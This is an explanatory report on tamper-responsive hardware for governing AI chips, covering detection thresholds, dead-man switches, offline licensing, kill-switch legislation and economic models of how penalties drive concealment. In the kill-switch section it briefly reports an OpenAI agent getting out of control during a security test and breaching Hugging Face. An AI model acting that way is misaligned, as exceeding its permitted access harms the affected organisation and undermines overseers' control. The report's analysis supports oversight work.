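likelihood ratio > (1 − π)C_F / (πC_M)

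The device should require stronger evidence before it responds if tampering is rare or false alarms are harmful, but it can act on weaker evidence if failing to detect tampering would be very harmful.

Suppose a sensor's readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 on an untouched device and 4 on a tampered one. Suppose also that one device in 10,000 has been tampered with, so π = 0.0001. For a reading *x*, the likelihood ratio is e^(4x − 8), which equals 1 at *x* = 2, halfway between the two averages, and grows about 55-fold with each further unit.

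Suppose a miss costs $1 million and a false alarm, which locks the device and requires a technician to visit, costs $1,000. C_F/C_M is then 0.001. The likelihood ratio has to exceed about 10, which corresponds to a reading of about 2.58. At that threshold, the device misses about 8% of tampering.

Now suppose the response destroys hardware worth $1 million. C_F/C_M rises to 1, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 9,999, and the threshold rises to about 4.30. The device now misses about 62% of tampering, although the sensor is the same and the tamperers are no more careful. If the device kept the old threshold, about one in every 200 readings from untouched devices would destroy the hardware.

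The higher threshold helps quieter tampering even more. If a gentler method produced an average reading of 2 instead of 4, the lower threshold would catch it about 28% of the time and the higher one about 1%. Working gently therefore cuts the chance of detection to roughly a third at the lower threshold, but to about a thirty-sixth at the higher one. A response that does more harm when mistaken, and so needs the higher threshold, can favor quiet tampering even before any tamperer has reacted to the penalty.

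If 1% of devices had been tampered with instead of 0.01%, the threshold for the severe response would fall to about 3.15, and the device would miss about 20% of tampering. Severe responses therefore make more sense where there is already good reason to suspect the owner. A sensor that gives very different readings for tampered and untouched devices would also help, because the threshold would matter less.

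### Milder responses and extra sensors

One remedy is to use more than one threshold, so that the device locks on weaker evidence and destroys itself only on stronger evidence. In the same example, the device could lock at 2.58 and destroy itself at 4.30. Of every 100 tampered devices, about 38 would destroy themselves, 54 would lock and 8 would do nothing.

The lock is the weakness of this arrangement. In a million devices, about 54 of the roughly 100 tampered ones would lock, along with about 5,000 untouched ones. The people handling locked devices would see roughly 92 false alarms for every case of tampering, and might start resetting devices without inspecting them properly. If the owner can authorize the reset, the lock doesn't stop an owner who tampers with the device. An AI governance scheme would need an outside authority to inspect the device before unlocking it.

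A lock may also prevent less harm than destruction would. In the threshold rule, C_M should include only the loss that the response could have prevented. If a thief can still extract the weights from a locked device later, locking it prevents little loss, and the fact that a mistaken lock does little harm isn't much of an advantage.

Zeroization can be a better mild response in that case. If the owner has a secure backup, recovering from a false alarm takes a few hours of work, while a real thief loses the secret for good. Designers want a response like this, which harms an attacker much more than an honest owner. It is harder to arrange when the owner is the suspect, because a tamperer and an honest owner both want a working chip. The closest equivalent might be to disable the chip temporarily and then inspect it.

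Another remedy is to add an independent sensor. Suppose the device in the example has two sensors with the same averages and errors, and adds their readings together. Even with the expensive response, it misses about 11.5% of tampering instead of 62%, and false alarms fall from about eight per million readings to four. Random errors seldom push both sensors far in the same direction at once, so two moderately high readings are stronger evidence than one.

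This result assumes that the sensors' errors are independent and that tampering affects both sensors. Even two quite different sensors might err together, because a cooling failure could change the resistance of a mesh and also disturb radio signals inside the case. If a tamperer disturbed only one sensor, the device would treat the other's normal reading as evidence against tampering and miss about 95% of such attacks, which is worse than having one sensor.

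The device could instead respond whenever either sensor crosses its own threshold of 4.30. It would still miss 62% of attacks that disturb one sensor and about 38% of those that disturb both. But false alarms from the two sensors would add up to about 17 per million readings. O'Gara and colleagues propose protections that "cross-check and cross-trigger each other." Cross-checking can prevent false alarms, while cross-triggering makes detection harder to avoid but causes more false alarms.

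### False alarms in a large cluster

O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alerts could cause problems in a cluster of thousands of AI chips. An invented fleet gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that a developer has 12,500 enclosures, each holding a server with eight accelerators, for a total of 100,000. Each enclosure triggers falsely once per 1,000 years on average. Over a 90-day training run, the fleet accumulates about 3,082 enclosure-years:

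12,500 × 90/365 ≈ 3,082

The developer can therefore expect about 3.1 false triggers. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−3.08), or about 95%.

The harm from these false triggers may be small. If every one ruined all eight accelerators in its enclosure, the developer would lose about 25 of 100,000 during the run. Ordinary hardware failures also interrupt large training runs, so engineers save their progress regularly and can restart from the last saved point. Three more interruptions in 90 days would be a nuisance, but probably wouldn't justify abandoning the protection.

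False alarms with a shared cause would be much worse. A power surge or cooling failure could affect hundreds of enclosures at once, a risk that an average false-alarm rate doesn't show. The cluster might be out of use for days if the lock is reversible, and the developer could lose a large part of it if the disablement is permanent. Routine maintenance could have a similar effect if the sensors can't distinguish a repair from an attack, as happened when Apple's Error 53 disabled repaired iPhones.

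Even a rate of one false trigger per 1,000 enclosure-years may be hard to achieve. In the single-sensor example, the threshold of 4.30 produces about eight false alarms per million readings. If each enclosure took one reading a day, with independent errors, that would be about three false triggers per 1,000 enclosure-years. Raising the threshold to about 4.55 would cut this to one, but the sensor would then miss about 71% of tampering on any one reading. Real sensors take readings far more often, but they can average them, and they have more chances to detect tampering that leaves lasting damage.

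A developer who wanted no more than a 5% chance of any false trigger during the run would need a rate of about one per 60,000 enclosure-years. Confirming this by observation would also be hard, because a manufacturer would need about 180,000 enclosure-years without a false trigger to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. Accelerated tests in heat, cold and vibration could provide some evidence sooner, but they might not reproduce the rare faults that cause false triggers.

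In a governance scheme, a false trigger also raises the suspicion that the owner has broken the rules. Conversely, a tamperer who sets off a sensor can blame a fault. With 3.1 false triggers expected per run, five or more would occur by chance in about one run in five, so one or two real attempts wouldn't stand out in the total.

Inspectors would have to examine each enclosure to find out what had happened, and a harsher response can leave them less to examine. A disabled IBM 4769 keeps some diagnostic functions, which engineers can use to determine what triggered the response. Physically destroying the device might also destroy its record of the cause.

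## Dead-man switches: acting when a signal stops

On many trains, the driver has to keep a handle or pedal pressed while the train is moving. If the driver collapses and lets go, the brakes come on. This is a dead-man switch, a mechanism that acts when an expected signal or authorization fails to arrive. It works without a sensor to recognize a heart attack, and the driver doesn't have to call for help or pull a brake.

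A dead-man switch needs a signal that is hard to produce when something is wrong. In 2003 a train driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, Australia, and an official inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had probably held the dead-man pedal in place. The train derailed, killing him and six passengers. Many trains also have a vigilance device, which applies the brakes unless the driver responds to periodic prompts.

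### Three ways to trigger a shutdown

A dead-man switch acts when a signal or current stops arriving. The IBM 4758 has a simple version, since its keys disappear if the battery current stops. By contrast, the sealed modules that banks use respond mainly when a sensor detects an intrusion, and a remote command, usually called a kill switch, takes effect when someone outside the device sends an instruction to shut it down.

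If somebody cuts the network connection, an internal sensor can still wipe a key, but a kill switch stops working because the instruction can't reach the chip. A dead-man switch starts counting down. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses a dead-man switch because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that may be in unknown places, shielded and offline.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four include kill switches and three include licenses that a chip needs to run, but only one includes both. A cruder option is to cut the power, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliable as a last resort if every chip is in a monitored facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that outsiders could probably confirm the shutdown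 from the site's power draw, but that cutting the power would also turn off any other important computing in the building.

### Regular "all OK" messages

A dead-man switch for AI chips can take the form of a regular report. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each accelerator could frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone should investigate any accelerator that fails to send it on schedule. Wiping a compromised accelerator's keys protects its data, but other people also need to know about the tampering so that nobody later puts sensitive work on the same machine.

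The message has to be difficult to fake. The device can sign it, as in attestation, and include a new random number that the verifier sends each time, so a recording of an old message would contain the wrong number. A train's vigilance device similarly prompts the driver for a response, which a driver slumped over the controls can't give.

In this scheme, a missing signal prompts an inspection rather than a shutdown, so an overt adversary can turn the inspectors away and keep using the chips.

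### How offline licensing works

Under offline licensing, a chip runs only while it holds a signed, limited authorization, so no on-site inspector is needed. CNAS compares this to the product licenses that unlock proprietary software. In a 2024 RAND report summarized by O'Gara and colleagues, Kulp and colleagues divide such a system into licenses, meters and throttling actions.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing scheme in detail. Each license is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs it with a private key. The chip stores the matching public key, so it can check a license but can't create one.

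When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for an unused license. It checks that the signature is valid, that the license names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than the last one it used. These checks prevent an owner from forging a license, sharing one among thousands of chips or using the same one twice. If the license passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the license's allowance to its meter and runs normally. The meter counts down with each clock cycle, and at zero the chip halts and looks for another license.

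Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. Kulp and colleagues list other quantities to meter, such as arithmetic operations, energy, or data moving between chips, which could help distinguish large training runs from other work. Throttling can also be selective, so a chip without a license might lose only its fast connections to other chips, which large training runs need.

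In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a later paper by Petrie, each security block on the chip first generates a random number, and the issuer returns a license valid only for that number. The chip therefore doesn't need a tamper-proof record of old licenses, but it has to make a request before every renewal.

Companies already sell chips with some of these features. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip. In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, but within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model. Petrie thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler to implement than such a limit, but warns that owners could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely on any chip that still accepts it.

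Neither product had to withstand a government or a company with a billion dollars at stake. In 2024, Petrie roughly estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take three months. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still classed on-chip metering as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. It also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

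### What a tamperer has to fake

If a module sends a signal only when it detects a problem, its owner can cut the connection before opening the case, and the regulator can't tell the disconnected module from a healthy one. A dead-man switch instead requires regular signals from the module. If they stop, the regulator inspects it or its license expires. To avoid both outcomes, a tamperer has to make the compromised module look healthy.

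Tamperers also have to keep faking the reports. If each daily report has an independent 2% chance of exposing the tampering, the chance of going undetected for 90 days is 0.98^90, or about 16%. More frequent reports give imperfect fakes more chances to be caught, but even hourly reports wouldn't help against someone who had copied the key that signs them, because that person could send perfect fakes.

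Offline licensing can keep the most valuable key off the device. In the main design of *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the chip contains only public keys, so a tamperer who reads its circuits finds no secret that would help forge a license. The issuer keeps the private key, preferably in an HSM. Anyone who stole it could license as many chips as they liked, so the paper suggests using different keys for different batches of chips.

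The owner could still tamper with the meter. If it recorded only a tenth of the chip's work, each license would last ten times as long. Kulp and colleagues suggest taking several readings and checking that they agree. Petrie adds that a disagreement has to penalize the owner, for example by canceling the rest of the current license. This penalty is fairly mild, because an honest owner with a faulty meter loses some running time and can ask for a replacement.

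Current chips are a weak basis for a dead-man switch. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations and data transfers, but Ansari notes that the counters were meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware, and rates them the weakest option against an adversary. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), most high-performance chips appear not to follow important security practices, including testing by outside experts. A dead-man switch on such a chip might work against an owner who only blocks alarms, but probably not against one who can alter the counters.

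A tamperer therefore still has an incentive to conceal tampering, but must do it differently. Avoiding a sensor may take one careful operation, whereas imitating a healthy device requires controlling its key or meter for as long as the tamperer wants to use the device. Whether that is harder depends almost entirely on how well the designers protected the key and meter.

### How long a license should last

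The sample license in Petrie's 2024 paper allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at a billion cycles per second would use them up in about 11.6 days.

Suppose a chip can hold at most *M* days of running time, and its owner tops it up to that limit every *T* days. If the issuer stops renewing, the chip can run for at most *M* more days. If the network fails just before a top-up, the chip has only *M* − *T* days left.

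| Most running time a chip can hold | Time between top-ups | Longest unauthorized use | Outage it can always survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 day | 2 days | 1 day |
| 11.6 days | 7 days | 11.6 days | 4.6 days |
| 11.6 days | 1 day | 11.6 days | 10.6 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 90 days | 60 days |

Topping up more often makes outages easier to survive without allowing any more unauthorized use, but it requires more administration. However, the longest outage an owner can survive is always shorter than the longest possible unauthorized use, so an issuer who wants honest owners to get through a two-week outage has to accept that someone could run the chips without approval for more than two weeks.

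Whether 11.6 days is too long depends on what the chips are doing. A developer with 100,000 accelerators uses 9 million chip-days in a 90-day training run. Under Petrie's 2024 design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license, but it could still have an unused one in memory. Someone who stole 10,000 chips with one unused license each could get about 116,000 chip-days, or 1.3% of such a run. The developer could get nearly 13% of the run's chip-days after the issuer cut it off, and could finish a run that had less than 11.6 days to go. The limit might not affect someone who only wanted to run a stolen model for an afternoon.

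These limits fail if owners save up extra licenses. Petrie suggests that regulators could require signed evidence that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing it new ones.

### Outages and isolated sites

A halted chip is undamaged and can resume work when a license arrives, but a long halt would be expensive for a large cluster. If an hour on one accelerator is worth $2, leaving 100,000 accelerators idle costs $4.8 million a day.

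*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communication or find another route. However, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A storm that took out both the power and the network would leave the chips unusable until someone could get new licenses to them, even if they had held a week's allowance beforehand. In Petrie's earlier design, the owner could keep spare licenses on site, but these could also keep the chips running after the regulator had refused to issue more.

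With "all OK" messages, an outage looks like tampering. A broken cable could silence thousands of devices at once, and inspectors could hardly visit them all that day. If inspectors learned to ignore outages, an owner could cause one deliberately and tamper with a few devices while it lasted. This would be harder if sensors kept recording on battery power during an outage and sent the record when the connection returned, provided the owner couldn't alter it.

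Some sites are deliberately kept offline. O'Gara and colleagues point out that many leading developers want to isolate their systems from outside networks to protect them from hackers. Licensing can accommodate this isolation better than frequent reporting can. Petrie suggests that the owner of isolated chips could email a list of their identification numbers to the regulator, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) allows for delivery on physical media. If each license must match a new random number, a courier would have to carry the numbers out and the licenses back before the allowance expired.

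### Who can withhold a license

According to *Resourced Authority* (2026), whoever holds the license signing key is the governance authority. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, that control is the purpose of the scheme. Governments or an international body could refuse to renew licenses as risks changed, pausing AI development even on chips already in use.

Owners would have good reason to worry that the issuer could refuse a license for political or commercial reasons, which would affect a company that depended on its chips much as confiscation would. O'Gara and colleagues add that a body with this much control would attract attackers even if it never abused its position. Petrie argues that chip manufacturers shouldn't decide who gets a license because they have a conflict of interest, such as wanting to avoid the bad publicity of denying one.

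Both of Petrie's papers suggest requiring several parties to sign each license. This makes theft and abuse harder but gives each signer more power to obstruct. If nine regulators held keys and a license needed six signatures, a thief would have to steal six keys. But any four regulators could stop every chip by refusing to sign, and so could the loss of four keys. Backups reduce the risk of loss but give thieves more copies to steal.

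### The dispute over kill switches

Chinese officials raised a similar worry in 2025 about Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed for China to comply with US export limits. That May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on advanced chips before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that there was one.

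A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips didn't have kill switches and shouldn't have them. He argued that a switch built into the hardware would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He said it wasn't comparable to the features that let people lock a lost phone remotely, because the phone's owner controls those. His security argument could be right even though Nvidia had sales in China to protect.

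Reber also recalled the Clipper chip, a 1990s design from the US National Security Agency that let the government listen to encrypted calls. O'Gara and colleagues also cite the chip, and say that privacy concerns and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. They conclude that any scheme for AI hardware needs strong protection against government abuse.

Reber's point about hackers applies most directly to remote commands. Someone who stole the key for a kill switch could turn off an honest owner's chips, whereas someone who stole a licensing key could only keep chips running. An attacker could still shut down licensed chips by destroying the issuer's keys or blocking renewals for long enough.

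CNAS argues that governing chips this way doesn't require secret monitoring or insecure backdoors. A published licensing scheme would address the complaint about secrecy, but it wouldn't reassure a Chinese buyer who mainly feared that the US government could disable the chips, because a US-controlled license would openly give the government that power.

On July 23, 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability if a system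 could cause catastrophic harm. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train and sets fines of up to $20 million a day, according to James's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (2026).

Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that lawmakers proposed the bill days after OpenAI disclosed a breach at the AI startup Hugging Face. One of OpenAI's agents had caused the breach after getting out of control in a security test. The bill would let officials intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer didn't intend. But James says it exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior, so it might not have covered the OpenAI case.

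The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its orders would go to the developer, whose staff could shut down a system on computers they control, so the bill doesn't depend on the built-in hardware switch that Nvidia opposes. Such an order wouldn't stop a stolen copy of the model running on someone else's chips. Offline licensing might stop that copy once the chips' licenses needed renewal.

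## Does a harsher response make tamperers more careful?

If a device responds more harshly to tampering, for example by destroying itself instead of locking, tamperers may hide their tampering more carefully. Economists have studied a very similar problem in law enforcement, where people who break the law also spend money on hiding it.

### The argument from concealment

The argument that harsh responses encourage concealment has three premises:

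1. The device responds only if it detects tampering.
2. Tamperers can lower the chance of detection by spending time and money on it, which is their concealment effort.
3. The more they would lose in the response, the more it is worth to them to avoid it.

If all three are true, a harsher response leads tamperers to put more effort into concealment, and the device catches a smaller share of them. Much the same argument applies to a dead-man switch. It doesn't have to detect anything, but a tamperer can still avoid its response by faking a healthy signal.

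A harsher response could make tamperers more careful without making the device less secure. Concealing tampering takes effort, so some people may decide that tampering is no longer worthwhile. A designer needs to know how many people would give up and how well the rest could hide their tampering.

### How economists came to include hiding

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time, given the chance of conviction and the severity of the punishment. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $10,000 would equally deter someone who cares only about the average loss. Since catching people is expensive, a government could save money by convicting very few offenders and punishing them very heavily. A chip designer could do the equivalent by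 connecting a cheap sensor to a very severe response.

Becker doubted that real offenders think only about averages. He cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the punishment, and inferred that offenders like taking risks. He also quoted a 1965 remark: "Certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." A self-destructing chip also has the disadvantage that nobody gains anything from its destruction, whereas the public receives the money from a fine.

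*The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970) gives another reason to limit severity. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he "had just as well take $5,000." Stigler called the additional deterrent against a larger offense marginal deterrence. To preserve it, the expected penalty has to rise with the size of the offense.

In Becker's model, offenders decide whether to break the law but do nothing to avoid getting caught. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, let offenders pay to lower the chance of detection, for example by buying a radar detector to avoid speeding fines. Malik found that the highest possible fine is then not always the best one. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, shows why with an example. If the fine is $100,000, lowering the chance of detection by one percentage point saves an offender $1,000 on average.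 If the fine is $200,000, the same reduction saves $2,000, so the offender would pay up to twice as much for it. This spending is a waste from society's point of view.

Punishing a violation discourages it, but also encourages those who still commit it to devote more resources to avoiding detection. Sanchirico calls this general rule the detection avoidance principle, and notes that Cesare Beccaria, an early theorist of punishment, described a version of it in 1764. Beccaria wrote that people commit further crimes to escape a savage penalty for the first.

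Price-fixing cartels provide some real-world evidence. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) report that cartels hid their activities in more elaborate ways as Europe and the United States stepped up enforcement of competition law. Members used private email accounts and unregistered phones, kept secretaries out of their dealings and met abroad, often in Switzerland. This fits the argument, but tougher enforcement can mean more investigation as well as larger fines, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the extra care came from the fines alone.

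### A model of the tamperer's choice

A simple model shows how deterrence and concealment interact. Suppose that a tamperer chooses an amount of concealment effort, *x*. The chance of detection is p(x), which falls as *x* rises. The tamperer loses *L* if detected, and the effort costs c(x). The best choice of *x* makes the total expected cost as small as possible:

p(x)L + c(x)

*On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates* (Friehe and Miceli, 2016) uses essentially the same expression for a criminal who can invest in avoiding detection.

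Now let p(x) = e^(−x) and c(x) = 10x. Each unit of effort costs 10 and cuts the chance of detection by about 63%. The tamperer should add effort until a little more would cost as much as it saved, which happens when e^(−x)L = 10. The chance of detection is then 10/L.

| Loss if detected | Chance of detection | Average loss from detection | Spending on concealment | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
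| 100 | 10% | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 46 | 56 |

When the loss rises tenfold, the tamperer spends twice as much on concealment and the chance of detection falls to a tenth. The total cost of tampering still rises, from about 33 to about 56, but without the extra concealment it would have risen to about 123. The extra concealment therefore cancels about three-quarters of the added deterrent.

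Suppose 100 people are considering tampering. Their possible gains range evenly from 0 to 100, and each person who tampers keeps the gain even if the device detects the tampering. Each person tampers if the gain exceeds the total cost. Under the milder response, about 67 people tamper and the device detects about 7 of them. Under the harsher one, about 44 people tamper and the device detects fewer than one on average. Undetected tampering falls from about 60 cases to about 44, so the harsher response helps even though the device detects hardly anyone.

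But if all 100 people would gain 80 from tampering, they all tamper under either response, and the harsher one raises undetected cases from 90 to 99. A harsher response therefore works best against people for whom tampering is barely worthwhile.

In this model, a harsher response never increases the total amount of tampering, because it never makes tampering more worthwhile. Friehe and Miceli found that harsher punishments could increase crime, but only if the authorities responded by putting less effort into detection. Something similar could happen with a tamper-responsive device if the designer raised the alarm threshold to avoid expensive false alarms. Inspectors might also check devices less carefully if they trusted the automatic response to stop tampering.

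### What the tamperer already stands to lose

The loss *L* includes the prize as well as any added penalty. If a device erases a key before a thief can read it, the thief loses the key. Someone hoping for a prize worth 900 therefore has a strong reason to hide even without an added penalty. The table uses the same model, but the tamperer now gets the prize only by avoiding detection, so the total cost includes the average loss of the prize.

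| Prize | Added penalty | Chance of detection | Total expected cost | Is tampering worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 20% | 26 | Yes |
| 50 | 100 | 6.7% | 37 | Yes |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 57 | No |
| 900 | 0 | 1.1% | 55 | Yes |
| 900 | 100 | 1.0% | 56 | Yes |
| 900 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 62 | Yes |

When the prize is 900, adding a penalty of 100 lowers the chance of detection only from 1.1% to 1.0%. The same penalty makes someone seeking a prize of 50 much more careful, and a penalty of 1,000 deters that person from tampering altogether.

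The argument that harsher responses encourage concealment is therefore fairly weak when the device protects something valuable. If a device already keeps tamperers from getting what they want, making it destroy itself as well gives them little extra reason to hide the tampering or to stop. The incentive to hide grows more when a device that only logs tampering starts erasing its keys, because a thief who doesn't mind being discovered later can ignore the log but has to avoid triggering the erasure.

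Overt adversaries therefore have a reason to avoid the sensor only if the device responds before they get what they want. This is why *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that discouraging them requires permanently disabling the accelerator before they can get around its protections.

Secrecy also limits how many people a covert adversary can use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that a company evading domestic rules would rely on a few trusted employees, since any of them could become a whistleblower, although it notes that dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. A state that had openly broken a treaty could assign thousands of experts to look for flaws. It might be much better than the company at avoiding the sensor, despite having less reason to hide.

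### Making concealment less effective

In the model, tamperers can push the chance of detection as close to zero as they like if they spend enough. That may not be possible if some other check, such as a random inspection, doesn't depend on how carefully they avoid the sensor. Suppose that this check catches 20% of tampering regardless of concealment effort, and that the sensor works as before on the rest. The chance of detection becomes:

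p(x) = 0.2 + 0.8e^(−x)

Raising *L* from 100 to 1,000 now lowers the chance of detection only from 30% to 21%. The total cost of tampering rises from about 51 to about 254, whereas without the check it rose from 33 to 56. A harsh response deters tampering much more if even a careful tamperer has a substantial chance of triggering it.

The check also makes spending on concealment less worthwhile. With *L* at 100, the tamperer spends about 21 on it instead of 23. Sanchirico favors this kind of remedy for the legal system, where investigators can reduce what an offender gets for each extra dollar of concealment. For example, shredding documents achieves less if employees have been encouraged to keep their own copies in case they later want to make a deal with prosecutors.

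Another approach, which Stanley (1995) considers, is to add a sanction for any concealment that investigators can establish. Sanchirico replies that this gives offenders a reason to hide their concealment, and that punishing the second cover-up gives them a reason to hide that too. The regress has no obvious end. The same difficulty arises with a device that destroys itself when someone interferes with a sensor, since tamperers would take more care to interfere without setting it off.

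Sanchirico also warns that making concealment harder can lead people to spend more on it. This happens in the model if each unit of effort becomes half as effective, so that p(x) = e^(−x/2). A tamperer facing a loss of 100 then spends about 32 on concealment instead of 23. But the tamperer's total expected cost rises from 33 to 52, and the chance of detection doubles to 20%.

That is wasteful if the aim is to reduce the resources society uses on concealment, which is Sanchirico's concern, but good for someone protecting a chip. A response ten times as harsh would raise the tamperer's total cost by only slightly more, to 56, while cutting the chance of detection to 1%. In this example, the better sensor provides almost the same deterrent and catches 20 times as large a share of those who still tamper.

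A better sensor may also shift attackers' effort elsewhere. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* examines offenders with several ways to avoid punishment, some of which the law can't restrict. It finds that deterring one kind of avoidance doesn't necessarily reduce avoidance overall. Similarly, a stronger tamper mesh could lead attackers to look for flaws in a module's software commands, where researchers found the serious weaknesses in the IBM 4758's banking system.

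### Incentive, selection and learning

Harsh responses and careful tampering can coincide for three reasons. The first is an incentive effect. In the model, people try harder to hide because they have more to lose. The second is a selection effect. If a device stops the tampering it detects, only undetected tampering can succeed. Third, a visible response can help tamperers learn what the device detects.

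The selection effect occurs even if no one changes their behavior. Suppose that 50 clumsy tamperers each have a 90% chance of detection and 50 skilled ones each have a 10% chance. On average, 5 clumsy and 45 skilled tamperers succeed. Skilled tamperers account for 90% of the successes, but only because the device stopped most of the clumsy ones.

A milder response would not fix this. It might let clumsy tamperers succeed too, and it wouldn't make skilled ones easier to detect. So even if successful tamperers are unusually careful, that isn't evidence that the response made them careful. To show that it did, researchers would need to find the same people, or similar ones, taking more care when the response was harsher.

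Selection also distorts the device's records. In this example, the log contains only half of the attempts, and clumsy tamperers made 45 of the 50 it contains. A designer who relied on the log might keep improving the sensor against people it already stops.

Changes in the log over time can be just as misleading. In the earlier example with 100 possible tamperers, the harsher response cut detected cases by about 93%, from an average of nearly 7 to less than 0.5, but it cut actual tampering by only about a third. *Detection avoidance and deterrence* (2008), which studies fines when criminals can invest in hiding, finds that tougher policies can produce fewer arrests while more people commit crimes. So a log with few alarms is poor evidence that a harsh response has worked, unless an independent check also finds little tampering.

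If a device shuts down in front of a tamperer, the tamperer learns that something set off a sensor and may try another approach on another device. A silent log would reveal much less, but silence is useful only if the response can wait. A module protecting a secret key has to erase it at once, even if the thief learns something from the erasure.

Defenders can learn from failed attempts too. Stigler argued that a criminal's chance of detection rises after each arrest, because the police come to know that person's habits. A manufacturer that received a record of an attempted intrusion could similarly use it to improve later devices. It can't do this if the attempt takes place in a private laboratory and nobody outside sees the damaged chip.

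### What practice costs

A response that destroys the device makes it harder to learn by trial and error, because each failure uses up a specimen. If the owner can reset a locked device, another attempt takes little more than time. Anderson and Markus Kuhn's 1996 paper *Tamper Resistance* reported that one laboratory usually needed about six copies of a chip to work out its design.

Losing devices matters less to a tamperer who has many of them. If learning to avoid a sensor ruined 50 accelerators, an owner of 100 would lose half, while an owner of 100,000 would lose 0.05%. Someone trying to take a secret from one particular device might get only one attempt, but could still practice on other devices of the same model.

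The value of practice also depends on whether a successful method works again. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that scaling up a physical attack depends on its success rate, the available equipment, and the time and cost per device. Stealing data might require only one compromised device, but escaping license limits could require thousands or millions. A method that takes a specialist several weeks per chip might therefore be good enough for stealing data but too slow for the owner of a large cluster who wants to escape license limits.

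If a method is easy to repeat, a harsher response can backfire. *Radar Detectors, Fixed and Variable Costs of Crime* notes that criminals may respond to a higher penalty with a one-time investment that reduces the cost of each later offense. The higher penalty always leaves them worse off, but over a certain range it may lead them to commit more crimes.

The same thing can happen with chips. Suppose an owner has 150 chips and would gain 60 from tampering with each of 100 of them, but only 20 from each of the other 50. The owner keeps these gains even after detection. With *L* at 100, concealment and the risk of detection cost about 33 per chip, as before. The owner tampers with only the 100 more valuable chips and makes a profit of about 2,700.

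The owner could also spend 4,000 on equipment that makes concealment ten times cheaper. Tampering with all 150 chips would then be worthwhile, but the profit would be only about 2,200, less than without the equipment, so the owner doesn't buy it. If *L* rises to 1,000, the profit without the equipment falls to about 400. With the equipment, the cost per chip is about 8, and tampering with all 150 chips brings in about 1,800 after paying for the equipment, so the owner buys it. The harsher response reduces the owner's profit by about a third but increases the amount of tampering by half.

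This depends on the price of the equipment and how harsh the response is. If the equipment cost 6,000 and *L* were 2,000, the owner would do best not to tamper at all. Designers can also make a method harder to reuse by varying the devices, as IBM did with the mesh layout in the 4765.

A covert adversary who tampers with many chips also faces a new chance of detection with each one. Stigler gives the chance of at least one conviction in *n* offenses as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of conviction for each offense. With a 1% chance of detection per chip, tampering with 100 chips leads to at least one detection about 63% of the time. One detection could expose the whole operation, so a covert adversary who wanted to keep the overall risk at 1% would have to reduce the risk per chip to about 0.01%. An overt adversary could accept the 1% risk per chip and lose about one chip in 100.

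These figures assume the chances are independent. If one method reliably avoids every sensor of the same design, success on the first few chips makes success on the others more likely, and the overall risk grows much more slowly.

### When an accident costs as much as a breach

A tamperer can be in much the same position as Stigler's thief. Suppose a chip disables itself permanently if anyone opens its case without permission. An owner who has found a way to open it unnoticed risks no further penalty by going on to copy the signing key. If the chip instead only locked after an unauthorized repair, but permanently disabled itself after an attempt to reach the key, the owner would still have a reason to stop at the repair.

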